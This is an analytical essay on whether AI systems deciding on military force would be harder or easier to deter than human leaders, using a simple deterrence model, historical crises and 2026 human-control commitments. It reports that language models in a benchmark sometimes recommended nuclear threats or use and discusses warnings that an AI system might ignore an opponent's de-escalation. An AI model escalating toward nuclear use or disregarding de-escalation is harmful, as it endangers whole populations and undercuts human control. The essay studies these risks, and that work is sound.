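# Would AI decision-makers be easier or harder to deter than human leaders?

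## What is deterrence, and what would it mean to deter an AI?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. A state practises it by threatening to answer an invasion with missiles, and a shop does so by putting up a sign saying it prosecutes thieves. Much of the theory dates from the decades after 1945, when nuclear weapons made the threatened losses enormous. Theorists had in mind human leaders such as presidents, party secretaries and generals, who can get frightened, misread a signal or go without sleep.

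Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for analysis and planning. If an AI system had to choose between attack and restraint, would threats work better or worse on it than on a human leader? Some people expect them to work worse, arguing that a machine with no fear, no voters and no wish to survive has no reason to heed a threat. Others expect them to work better, because a system that calmly weighs consequences would take a serious threat seriously when a proud or panicking leader might not. Both views are plausible, but they are mostly about different things, as a little algebra shows.

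### What a threat needs in order to work

The standard account comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes Schelling's version of deterrence as a mix of believable threats and assurances that keeps an adversary from doing something unwelcome. Compellence is the use of a threat to make an opponent do something or undo something it has already done. For example, a state might use deterrence to keep a neighbour's troops from crossing a river, and compellence to make them withdraw if they had already crossed. Deterrence has failed once someone uses force, but compellence can include limited force and still succeed.

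In a real crisis, holding an opponent back and forcing it to act tend to be hard to tell apart. Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, points out that coercion and counter-coercion often happen at the same time, so the distinction can disappear. The distinction may also be a Western one. Lonergan cites work by Dima Adamsky suggesting that in Russian thinking, deterrence is a continuum that carries on into the fighting.

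A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening to retaliate by destroying something the attacker values. Denial means making sure an attack would fail, for instance with air defences or a fortified border. Much of what people say about fearless machines applies only to punishment, because an opponent that does not mind being hurt may still see no point in an attack that is bound to fail.

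Whichever method a state chooses, it needs capability, credibility and communication. It must be able to carry out its threat, the target must think it likely to do so, and the target must have received the message and understood which act would bring punishment. Each condition depends on what the target believes, so a bomber force that the target has never heard of does not deter it. Lonergan's summary of Schelling adds that the threatening state must know what its adversary values and reassure the adversary that it will be spared if it behaves well.

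Johnson's list of conditions also includes rationality on both sides, which AI calls into question. Johnson concludes that existing theories of deterrence do not apply in an age of AI and autonomous systems, because they rest on human reasoning, human perception and finely judged signals between people. This conclusion seems somewhat too broad. Parts of the theory do depend on human psychology, but its core requires only an actor whose choices respond to expected gains and losses. We can investigate whether a given AI system is such an actor, which is easier once that core is written down.

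### A simple model

Suppose an actor, human or machine, is considering an attack. It gains B if the attack goes unpunished, loses C if punishment follows, and neither gains nor loses if it holds back. It believes that punishment has probability p, and it gives the threatened loss a weight w, the cost weight. At w = 1 the loss matters to it in full, and at w = 0 the loss doesn't matter to it at all. Humans can also have a w below 1. One example is a ruler in a deep bunker who cares little for the people above ground.

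The expected value of attacking is then

(1 − p)B − pwC

and the actor attacks if this comes out above zero. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p turns the condition into B > p(B + wC). The actor therefore attacks as long as p is below

p* = B / (B + wC)

and holds back once p is above it. This p* is the deterrence threshold, the lowest believed probability of punishment at which a decision-maker holds back. (Exactly at the threshold, attack and restraint are worth the same, and the model lets restraint win.) A low threshold means that even a faint chance of punishment is enough.

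Let B be 10 and C be 90, so the threatened loss is nine times the prize. The threshold then depends on w as follows.

| Cost weight w | Threshold p* | Punishment C that would bring p* back to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 10/19, about 0.53 | 900 |
| 0 | 10/10 = 1 | none is large enough |

A leader who counts the loss in full is deterred by a one-in-ten chance of punishment. An actor that counts only a tenth of the loss is deterred only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not. An actor that gives the loss no weight (w = 0) will attack if it sees any chance of escaping punishment.

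The last column follows from w appearing in the formula only as a multiplier of C. Caring a tenth as much about a loss has the same effect as facing a loss a tenth the size, so a state can in principle make up for an opponent's partial indifference with a heavier threat, but no threat can make up for complete indifference. The gap between a small w and a w of zero therefore matters much more than it looks, and anyone who claims that threats mean nothing to machines is claiming that w is exactly zero.

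Denial instead lowers B, the attacker's gain. If better defences halve the prize from 10 to 5, the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.05 at w = 1, and from 0.53 to about 0.36 at w = 0.1. At w = 0 it stays at 1, because an actor that gives losses no weight would still attack for the smaller prize. Denial would stop such an actor only if it left nothing to win. The formula already includes some denial, because it assumes that a punished attacker forfeits the gain as well as suffering the loss. Certain punishment therefore stops even an actor that is indifferent to losses, since it would gain nothing by attacking.

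The model also depends on reassurance, because it assumes that an actor loses nothing by showing restraint. Suppose the actor thinks there is a 20% chance of suffering the same loss even if it behaves. At w = 1, the value of restraint then falls from zero to −18, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.28, so the actor is harder to deter. Johnson likewise argues that fear of what an adversary will do later can give even a rational actor a reason to start a war it expects to lose.

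### Fearlessness and calculation are separate claims

The claim that an AI lacks fear is about w, while the claim that it calculates better is about how accurately it judges p, B and C. Both can be true of the same machine, and one can make it easier to deter while the other makes it harder.

Suppose the prize is still 10 and the loss 90, and the real chance of punishment is 0.30. A human leader with full cost weight who wrongly believes the chance is only 0.05 attacks, because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.10. A machine with the same cost weight that correctly estimates the chance at 0.30 holds back, so better calculation prevents a war. But if the machine's cost weight is only 0.1, its threshold rises to 0.53, and it attacks even though it knows the chance is 0.30. Better forecasting would not change the result, because its estimate is already correct.

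Judging threats accurately does not always make a decision-maker easier to deter. If the real chance of punishment is only 0.05, a nervous leader who estimates it at 0.20 will hold back, but a machine that correctly judges the threat to be mostly bluff will not. Calling a decision-maker deterrable therefore means that it has a low threshold and reads threats accurately enough for the threshold to matter.

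An outside observer will have trouble telling the two failures apart, because both lead to the same attack. Suppose an AI system attacks despite that 0.30 chance. It may have counted the loss in full but believed the chance was below 0.10. Or it may have believed the true figure but had a cost weight below about 0.26, which raises the threshold above 0.30. Clearer signals might have corrected the misreading, but they would not have changed the low cost weight, which calls for a heavier threat or a better defence.

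The model simplifies deterrence to one actor making one choice, with no reply from the other side and no memory of earlier crises, and it represents everything a state might lose as a single number. It is still useful for keeping the two claims separate and for checking whether an argument about w has turned into an argument about p.

### Three kinds of AI decision-maker

An AI decision-maker here means an AI system whose output settles a decision about force without a further human decision. Decision-support AI instead gives forecasts, options or recommendations to a human, who then decides. Lonergan warns that "military AI" is not a single thing. This is true even among AI decision-makers, because the sources of w and p differ between designs.

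The simplest design is a fixed rule that triggers a set action when sensors detect certain conditions. An automated launch system, which can fire weapons under set conditions without a further human order, would usually work this way. Such a rule doesn't include B, C or an estimate of p, so a threat made while the system is running has no effect unless the programmers made that threat one of the conditions. Before the programmers switch the system on, an adversary can try to deter them.

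Engineers can also train a system to maximise a score. They run it through a very large number of simulated conflicts and adjust it so that choices which scored well become more likely. The score then determines the cost weight, w. If the score subtracts the full value of a lost city, and the training works, the system will act roughly as though w were 1. If the designers counted captured ground but left out the cities, w for cities is zero, and diplomats cannot persuade the system to raise it. The designers could also set the penalty so high that w exceeds 1, making the system more cautious than a leader who counts every loss in full. The system also learns its estimate of p in training. If its simulated enemies always backed down, it would have learned that threats are empty, and it might continue to act on that belief against an enemy who would carry them out.

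A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which people can ask to reason and make choices in words. As an agent, it receives a description of the situation, picks an action, and receives a description of what happened next. Unlike the other two designs, it can take in a threat stated in a sentence, as diplomats would state it, and its training text probably includes plenty of crisis history and some deterrence theory. But no one sets its cost weight directly. The weight it gives to losses emerges from its training and the wording of its instructions, and may not be one stable number.

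Some evidence suggests that it does not. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to recommend one of five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in shuffled order. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

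In terms of the model above, that looks like a threshold that changes from run to run, though the test used single multiple-choice questions and did not measure thresholds. It also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a panel of generals would have been more consistent. It does show that it is risky to assume a language model has a single, fixed cost weight.

Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build a generative AI model find it hard to trace why it produced a particular output, and this instability makes the problem worse for an adversary. Schelling's deterrer has to know what the other side values. If an AI followed a fixed rule, a spy could steal the rule, and if it maximised a score, a spy could learn a good deal by stealing the score. An adversary would learn less from a stolen language model, unless it ran the model many thousands of times on situations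 that resemble the coming crisis.

### Where things stand at the end of 2026

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements. It is a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, which last reviewed it in July 2026.

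| State | Substance of the commitment | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Report to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever the use of AI | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
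| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field | Report to the same review conference, 2026 |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, November 2024 |
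| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI |

These sentences are weaker than they look side by side, because the states have not agreed on what the words mean. The US Defense Department adopted a definition in 2012 under which a human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine can act without that person's input. A system with a human on the loop would count as an AI decision-maker, since its decisions take effect unless somebody intervenes. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of key terms. Russia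 opposes including "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear definition in international law.

The commitments are also narrow, since they concern nuclear weapons and the language on conventional weapons is looser. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States affirms "human control" for nuclear decisions but speaks only of "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the first draft of a 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear use that the published version omits.

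On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly sought a firmer commitment by passing resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the Singapore research school RSIS, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The votes suggest that these governments are very reluctant to let outsiders bind them. They don't show a wish to let machines decide, since a government can accept the principle of human control and still refuse to publish a doctrine affirming it.

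The newest commitment covers more than nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that a president weighs the evidence for an hour, or that an officer presses a button because a screen turned red.

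At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

Machines already do some of the analysis and advising that come before a decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, for analysing and interpreting very large data streams. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the testimony and describes a possible next step, in which algorithms would draw up a list of responses for a president with minutes to choose.

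Militaries use AI more openly outside the nuclear field. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the American military used Anthropic's language model Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has signed an agreement that lets the military use its model Grok in classified systems. The article also quotes Kenneth Payne, a scholar at King's College London who has run simulated nuclear crises between language models, as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Payne added that armed forces already use such systems to advise human strategists and will do so more as the systems improve.

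As far as anyone has disclosed, no AI decides on nuclear war by itself, so evidence about such an AI has to come from theory and simulation. Human leaders with AI advisers already exist. None of the commitments in the table forbids that arrangement, and the advice can change a leader's estimates of p, B and C before the leader decides.

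## How reliably can human leaders be deterred?

To judge whether an AI would be harder or easier to deter than a human leader, we need to know how hard human leaders are to deter. Some leaders have backed down because they feared war, while others have attacked enemies they knew would fight back. Scholars who studied largely the same crises disagree, with some concluding that threats usually work and others that they hardly ever do.

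### Fear in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent the navy to stop further shipments and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Because the missiles had already arrived, that demand was compellence. The crisis also tested deterrence, since either side could have attacked but neither did.

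The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, explained his restraint in a letter to Kennedy on 26 October (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). He wrote that his government understood "perfectly well that if we attack you, you will respond the same way". Only lunatics or suicides would attack on those terms, he wrote, and "We, however, want to live". In the terms of the model, he put p close to 1 and C close to total loss, and he gave C full weight.

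Khrushchev's letter is weak evidence of what he felt, because he wrote it to get a deal. In it he also assured Kennedy that every weapon in Cuba was defensive and asked for a promise not to invade the island. But he later told much the same story to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor. According to *The Cuban missile crisis* (Cousins, 1977), Khrushchev asked his military advisers whether they could promise that standing firm would not kill 500 million people. Cousins quotes him as saying that they looked at him as though he were mad or a traitor. They were worried instead that China or Albania would accuse Moscow of weakness.

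That version is flattering to Khrushchev, but better evidence supports the main point. In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) used declassified documents and interviews with officials from both countries to reconstruct what Kennedy and Khrushchev were thinking. They conclude that both leaders moved towards compromise because they feared war. Kennedy made concessions over the American missiles in Turkey and was willing to consider doing so publicly. Khrushchev accepted a humiliation that contributed to his removal from office two years later.

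Threats had also helped cause the crisis. According to Lebow and Stein, Khrushchev's nuclear threats and false claims of superiority prompted Kennedy to speed up the American missile programme. That build-up, together with the missiles in Turkey, convinced Khrushchev that he had to protect the Soviet Union and Cuba. By making itself look more dangerous to attack, each side had also made the other more afraid of doing nothing.

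Not everyone in the crisis shared this fear. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) write in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, would have launched a suicidal first strike on the United States if he had controlled the Soviet missiles. In *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, its introduction to Khrushchev's taped memoirs, Time refers to Castro's "apocalyptic recklessness". So the deterrence threshold in Cuba depended a good deal on who controlled the weapons, and the human leaders being compared with AI include both Khrushchev and Castro.

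### Anger and revenge

Nuclear deterrence rests on a promise to retaliate after a devastating attack, when retaliation can no longer save anyone. A leader who cared only about future consequences would have little reason to keep that promise, yet almost everyone believes it. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi attribute this belief to the human desire for revenge. They argue that people evolved to enjoy hurting those who have hurt them, because groups known to hit back suffered fewer attacks. People recognise this desire in each other, so an attacker expects retaliation even when it would be pointless.

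A defender's desire for revenge therefore raises the attacker's estimate of p. But a vengeful leader is also harder to deter. If hurting the enemy is satisfying in itself, that satisfaction adds to B and raises the threshold. McDermott and her co-authors distinguish the desire for revenge from ordinary anger, which aims to make the other side behave better and can end once it does. They cite an experiment by Halperin and colleagues on the Arab-Israeli conflict, in which making people angry increased their willingness to compromise, while stirring up hatred reduced it. A threat can work on an angry leader who still wants something from the opponent, but it is much less likely to work on one who wants the opponent gone.

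Much of this argument comes from evolutionary reasoning and laboratory studies, and results from students in brain scanners may not apply to a head of government with a staff. Some historical cases do fit the argument, however. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) point to 1898. Two administrations had tried to avoid a war with Spain, but the destruction of the American warship *Maine* in Havana harbour enraged Congress, which chose war.

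Feelings also distort the cost weight, w. Pauly and McDermott mention "psychic numbing", the finding that people become relatively less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows. A leader numbed in this way has a higher deterrence threshold. Human leaders do not reliably have a w of 1, especially when the threat is to millions of strangers.

Leaders have tried to deter adversaries by faking rage, with poor results. President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he was so angry about communism that no one could stop him from using nuclear weapons. A senior North Vietnamese diplomat later said that his side had seen a president trying to look unpredictable while withdrawing his troops, which left him with less and less force to threaten them with.

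### How leaders misjudge threats

A leader who is calm and wants to survive can still misjudge whether an attack is worthwhile. Pauly and McDermott describe two common errors that make an attack look better than it is. People at the top of hierarchies overestimate how much they control events, and leaders tend to be overconfident about winning. In the model, the first error makes C look smaller, because the leader expects to stop the war before losses mount, and the second makes B look larger. Pauly and McDermott's example is the expectation that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators in 2003.

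Leaders are most prone to wishful thinking when they badly need an attack to succeed. Lebow and Stein have long argued that leaders under strong pressure to challenge an opponent start to ignore the opponent's warnings or react to them violently. If so, threats work less well on the leaders who most need to be deterred.

Leaders also misread their opponents. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders see their adversaries as more united and disciplined than they are. They know how divided their own government is, and they assume that the other side knows it too. An accident or a local commander's decision then looks like a deliberate message. During the missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy could easily have read it as Khrushchev's choice to escalate. Such mistakes may be most dangerous at the start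 of a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) see some sign that crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages, because neither side yet knows the other's red lines or how its own moves will look.

People also take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this in *Prospect Theory* (1979) by offering people hypothetical choices about money. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, even though its average loss was 3,200. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the sure 3,000. A leader who thinks holding back means losing territory or power is in the position of the people facing the sure loss.

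Even an unbiased actor would show some of this willingness to gamble, because it is harder to deter when restraint also brings a loss, as in the earlier example of an actor that feared punishment even if it behaved. If restraint means a loss of L, the threshold becomes (B + L) / (B + wC). The bias that Kahneman and Tversky found would raise it further.

Anwar Sadat's decision to attack Israel in 1973 shows how much the consequences of restraint can matter. Lebow and Stein report that the Egyptian president and his staff openly acknowledged that Egypt was weaker and had no doubt that Israel would fight. But Egyptians were pressing him to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied in 1967, and he had given up on diplomacy. He also expected the military balance to get worse. When Israel bought new fighters and bombers to strengthen deterrence, he took it as a reason to attack sooner.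 His officers planned to seize a strip of land by surprise, shelter it behind anti-aircraft missiles, and wait for other countries to impose a ceasefire. That plan reduced C and gave him a chance of keeping some of B even after Israel hit back.

### A failure step by step: July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is a good case to examine because a record of one leader's private estimates survives. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia and asked Germany for support. Russia might come to Serbia's defence, France was Russia's ally, and Britain might join them. Germany promised its support anyway on 5 and 6 July. Soon afterwards the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant Kurt Riezler what outcomes he thought possible. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) reconstructs his estimates from Riezler's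 record.

| Outcome | How likely Bethmann thought it | What he thought it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only | About as likely as a continental war | More prestige for Austria-Hungary and a diplomatic success for Germany |
| Continental war against Russia and France | About as likely as a local war | A war that Germany had a reasonable chance of winning |
| World war against Russia, France and Britain | Possible, but less likely | Quite possibly a disaster for Germany |

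Bethmann's B was the local war. Russia and Britain were separate threats, each with a different p and C. He put the chance of Russian intervention at half or more, but he did not think that fighting Russia and France would be ruinous. He thought a war that included Britain would be ruinous, but he considered it less likely.

Some invented figures show how this could have been a gamble. Suppose the local war was worth 10 to Bethmann, the continental war −10 and the world war −90. If the chance of world war was q and the other two outcomes were equally likely, their values cancel out and the gamble was worth −90q. If restraint was worth zero, any chance of British entry would have stopped him. But he was deeply pessimistic about Germany's position and saw that Russia was less and less willing to tolerate Austrian policy in the Balkans. If he valued restraint at −10, the gamble made sense to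 him as long as q was below about 0.11. If he valued it at −20, the limit was about 0.22.

Reports of Russian military preparations reached Berlin from 26 July, and Bethmann soon concluded that Russia would probably fight. He didn't change course, because he had accepted that risk three weeks earlier. Instead, he worked to make sure that Russia got the blame.

Britain's warnings had more power to change Bethmann's mind, but for several days he discounted them. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, dropped hints between 25 and 28 July, and the navy kept its fleet together instead of dispersing it as planned. Bethmann worried that Britain and France might think Germany was bluffing and bluff in return by supporting Russia. After a clearer British warning arrived on the night of 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. But the Austrian leaders had already committed themselves, and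 he gave up when news of Russia's mobilisation arrived. Until Britain declared war on 4 August, some German leaders still hoped it would stay out.

Bethmann believed Russia's threat and was not deterred by it. Britain's threat failed largely because he believed it too late. Fearon does not think Bethmann was foolish to doubt Britain. Its cabinet was preoccupied with a possible civil war over Ireland, and even a government that did not want to fight would have had reason to sound willing. Many historians believe an earlier and blunter warning might have prevented the war.

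### Do threats usually work?

Political scientists have tried to estimate how often threats succeed by counting outcomes across many cases, since a single case cannot establish a rate. They distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a rival from seriously considering a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which is an attempt to stop a particular attack that already looms. Most of these counts cover immediate deterrence on behalf of another country, as when Russia tried to protect Serbia.

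In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) studied 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one country tried to deter an attack on another. Threats succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting and when it had the stronger local forces. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. In a later set of 58 crises, they counted 34 successes (59%).

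Lebow and Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes among them. The two teams agreed on what deterrence meant but disagreed on how to tell that it had happened. Huth and Russett looked at behaviour, such as whether a state moved its troops and issued threats. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted historical evidence, such as documents, that one side seriously meant to attack and the other to resist. Huth and Russett objected that without fixed rules, scholars who know how a crisis ended can interpret the intentions to fit the outcome.

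Fearon sees a deeper problem than the dispute over coding, which is that states choose whether to start a crisis. If a defender looks likely to fight, most potential attackers don't challenge it, and the few that do want the prize badly enough to accept a war. The defender's threats are then believable but tend to fail. A defender that looks weak attracts opportunists, who back down as soon as it resists.

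A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Two defenders each face 100 potential attackers, whose deterrence thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A potential attacker starts a crisis only if its threshold is above its current estimate of p, and it attacks only if its threshold is still above its estimate after the defender issues a threat.

| | Firm defender | Doubtful defender |
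|---|---|---|
| Estimate of p before the crisis | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| States that start a crisis | 40 | 90 |
| Estimate of p after the defender's threat | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| States that back down | 10 | 40 |
| States that attack | 30 | 50 |
| Success rate of threats in crises | 25% | 44% |

The firm defender makes more believable threats and suffers fewer attacks, but a scholar who counted only crises would rate it much worse at deterrence, because the 60 states that never challenged it would not appear in any data set.

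Fearon finds the same pattern in German behaviour. In the 1903 dispute, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and did not expect the United States to interfere. Theodore Roosevelt massed ships in the Caribbean and hinted at trouble, and Germany accepted arbitration, though he probably would not have gone to war. Russia's threat in 1914 was far more believable but did not deter Germany.

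This could explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. Excluding cases in which the threats did not look serious would have left them with the most determined challengers. Their own explanation, that leaders under pressure stop listening, predicts similarly few successes, so we cannot tell from the low count whether the leaders were biased or determined. *Practicing Coercion* reanalysed both teams' data to find which conditions were necessary or sufficient for success, and concluded that Lebow and Stein's evidence supports deterrence theory better than the evidence its defenders had collected.

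Later researchers have tried to improve the statistics. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure. Signorino and Tarar (2006) argue that standard statistical models give misleading answers when each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so they instead fit a model of the crisis itself to the data. Researchers still have no agreed figure for how reliably deterrence works. Bell and Macdonald (2019) note that some studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on how crises end, while others have found a limited or substantial effect.

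Even a leader's own claim that a threat worked may be weak evidence that it did. Harry Truman said he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat, but Lebow and Stein note that nobody can find a record of the threat. And a country that holds back after a threat may never have planned to attack.

### The nuclear taboo

The biggest success claimed for deterrence is that the Cold War never became a third world war. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, held that nuclear weapons make the possible losses so obvious that leaders cannot miscalculate them. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes his claim that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero", and notes that there has still been no nuclear exchange, despite the war in Ukraine. Others doubt that nuclear weapons are what prevented a third world war.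 The political scientist John Mueller argued that memories of the Second World War were enough to hold both superpowers back.

Deterrence is also a poor explanation for why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 against countries that could not retaliate with their own. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders came to see nuclear use as wrong, and that this restrained the United States in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Unlike a threat, a taboo imposes an added penalty, M, on the user whether or not anyone retaliates. If B is 10 and M is 12, the leader holds back even at p = 0.

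Survey experiments suggest that M is small for much of the American public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical stalled war with Iran. Nearly 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers, even when the attack would kill two million civilians.

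People answering a survey bear no responsibility for the decision, and leaders may behave differently. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of wargames played by American officials and experts, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. These players resemble real decision-makers more closely than survey respondents do, so the taboo may be stronger among leaders than among voters. However, neither surveys nor wargames can show what a president would do while losing a real war.

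### What a machine would have to beat

None of this evidence gives us a deterrence success rate to compare an AI against. Huth and Russett's 59% and Lebow and Stein's one in five both cover only cases where a state had already decided to start a crisis. An AI that started crises only over things it valued very highly could be easier to deter than most humans and still appear harder to deter on either measure.

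A fair test would put the machine and the human in the same situation with the same information. In October 1962 the threat was plain and the possible loss enormous, and a machine could hardly have done better than Kennedy and Khrushchev, though it could easily have done better than Castro. There was more room for improvement in July 1914, when a machine in Bethmann's position might have taken the risk of British entry more seriously at the start of the month, if the evidence available in Berlin supported that estimate. Better forecasting would have helped much less in 1973, because Sadat already knew that Israel would fight. A machine in his position would have held back only if it had given less weight to the Sinai or more to Egyptian losses. Against an opponent that cannot retaliate, a machine would need a reason other than fear of retaliation not to use nuclear weapons.

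## Does a decision-maker without fear or a wish to survive have anything to lose?

Khrushchev said he showed restraint in 1962 because he and his colleagues wanted to live. An AI system has no life of that kind to lose. It cannot burn or starve, it has no children in the target city, and most people assume it feels nothing when it processes a casualty estimate. If threats of punishment work by frightening people, an AI decision-maker would give them little weight, so its cost weight, w, would be close to 0 and its deterrence threshold close to 1.

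The strongest reason to think AI would be harder to deter than a human leader is that an AI without fear would have nothing to lose. It is hard to dispute that AI systems lack fear, since they don't have bodies or an evolved dread of death, but the step from having no fear to having nothing to lose is weak.

### Payne and Johnson on machines without fear

Kenneth Payne set out an influential version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Until now, he writes, "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds" have made all strategy. An AI has no biologically evolved emotions or motives and does not get tired. Leaders in the Berlin and Cuba crises were confused and afraid, and the thought of nuclear war seems to have made them more cautious. Some Cold War strategists hoped to replace emotion with game theory but failed. Payne thinks AI could succeed, and that this may be its greatest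 risk.

He allows that designers might program machines to imitate human motives, and that a machine free of human biases might sometimes decide better. He doesn't claim that machines would be reckless. Summing up his later work in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he says that AI systems lack the "embodied, emotional substrate" of human strategic judgement, "for better and for worse".

In 2018 he worried most about a mismatch between the machine and the people it serves. People often don't know what they want, or how badly they want it, until the fighting starts. A president might realise halfway through a crisis that a disputed island isn't worth losing a city, while a machine following last year's instructions would carry on. In the model, a human leader's B and w can change as the danger becomes real, but the machine's stay as its designers set them.

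Payne also makes a more specific claim about loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. People fight hard for what they already hold, which favours defenders. Machines don't share the tendency, so he expects AI to favour attackers. In the model, a human attacker who minds losses twice as much as equal gains can be modelled as having a w of 2. With the usual prize of 10 and loss of 90, that gives a threshold of about 0.05. A machine without loss aversion has a w of 1 and a threshold of 0.10. The machine is harder to deter, as Payne expects, but a one-in-ten chance of punishment still stops it.

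James Johnson puts more emphasis on fear. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) describes a theory that nuclear weapons deter through non-rational dread rather than calculation of risk. He adds that frightened people generally take fewer risks than enraged ones. Machine-learning systems reach decisions by computation, without the moral and emotional side of human judgement.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson also warns that a system programmed to pursue tactical advantage aggressively might ignore an opponent's attempt to de-escalate, or mistake it for preparation for an attack. He adds that if machines make the decisions and do most of the fighting, a miscalculation may seem less serious because fewer people are at risk, though he calls this second point speculative.

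Payne and Johnson therefore worry about different parts of the model. Payne is mainly concerned with where a machine's motives come from, which affects B and w. Johnson's argument about dread also concerns w, but his point about misread signals concerns p, and his point about fewer lives at risk implies a smaller C. Neither of these last two points shows that machines are indifferent to threats. Better training might teach a system to read signals, and an army of robots would also reduce C for a human leader. Johnson expects AI to weaken deterrence, while Payne is more open to the possibility that it could strengthen or weaken it.

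### Can a number do the work of fear?

A chess program isn't afraid of losing its queen, but it normally won't use the queen to take a pawn that another piece protects. Chess players usually value a queen at nine pawns, the same ratio of loss to prize as in the model's running example. The threat of punishment deters the program, which only needs to foresee the recapture and score the loss of its queen as bad.

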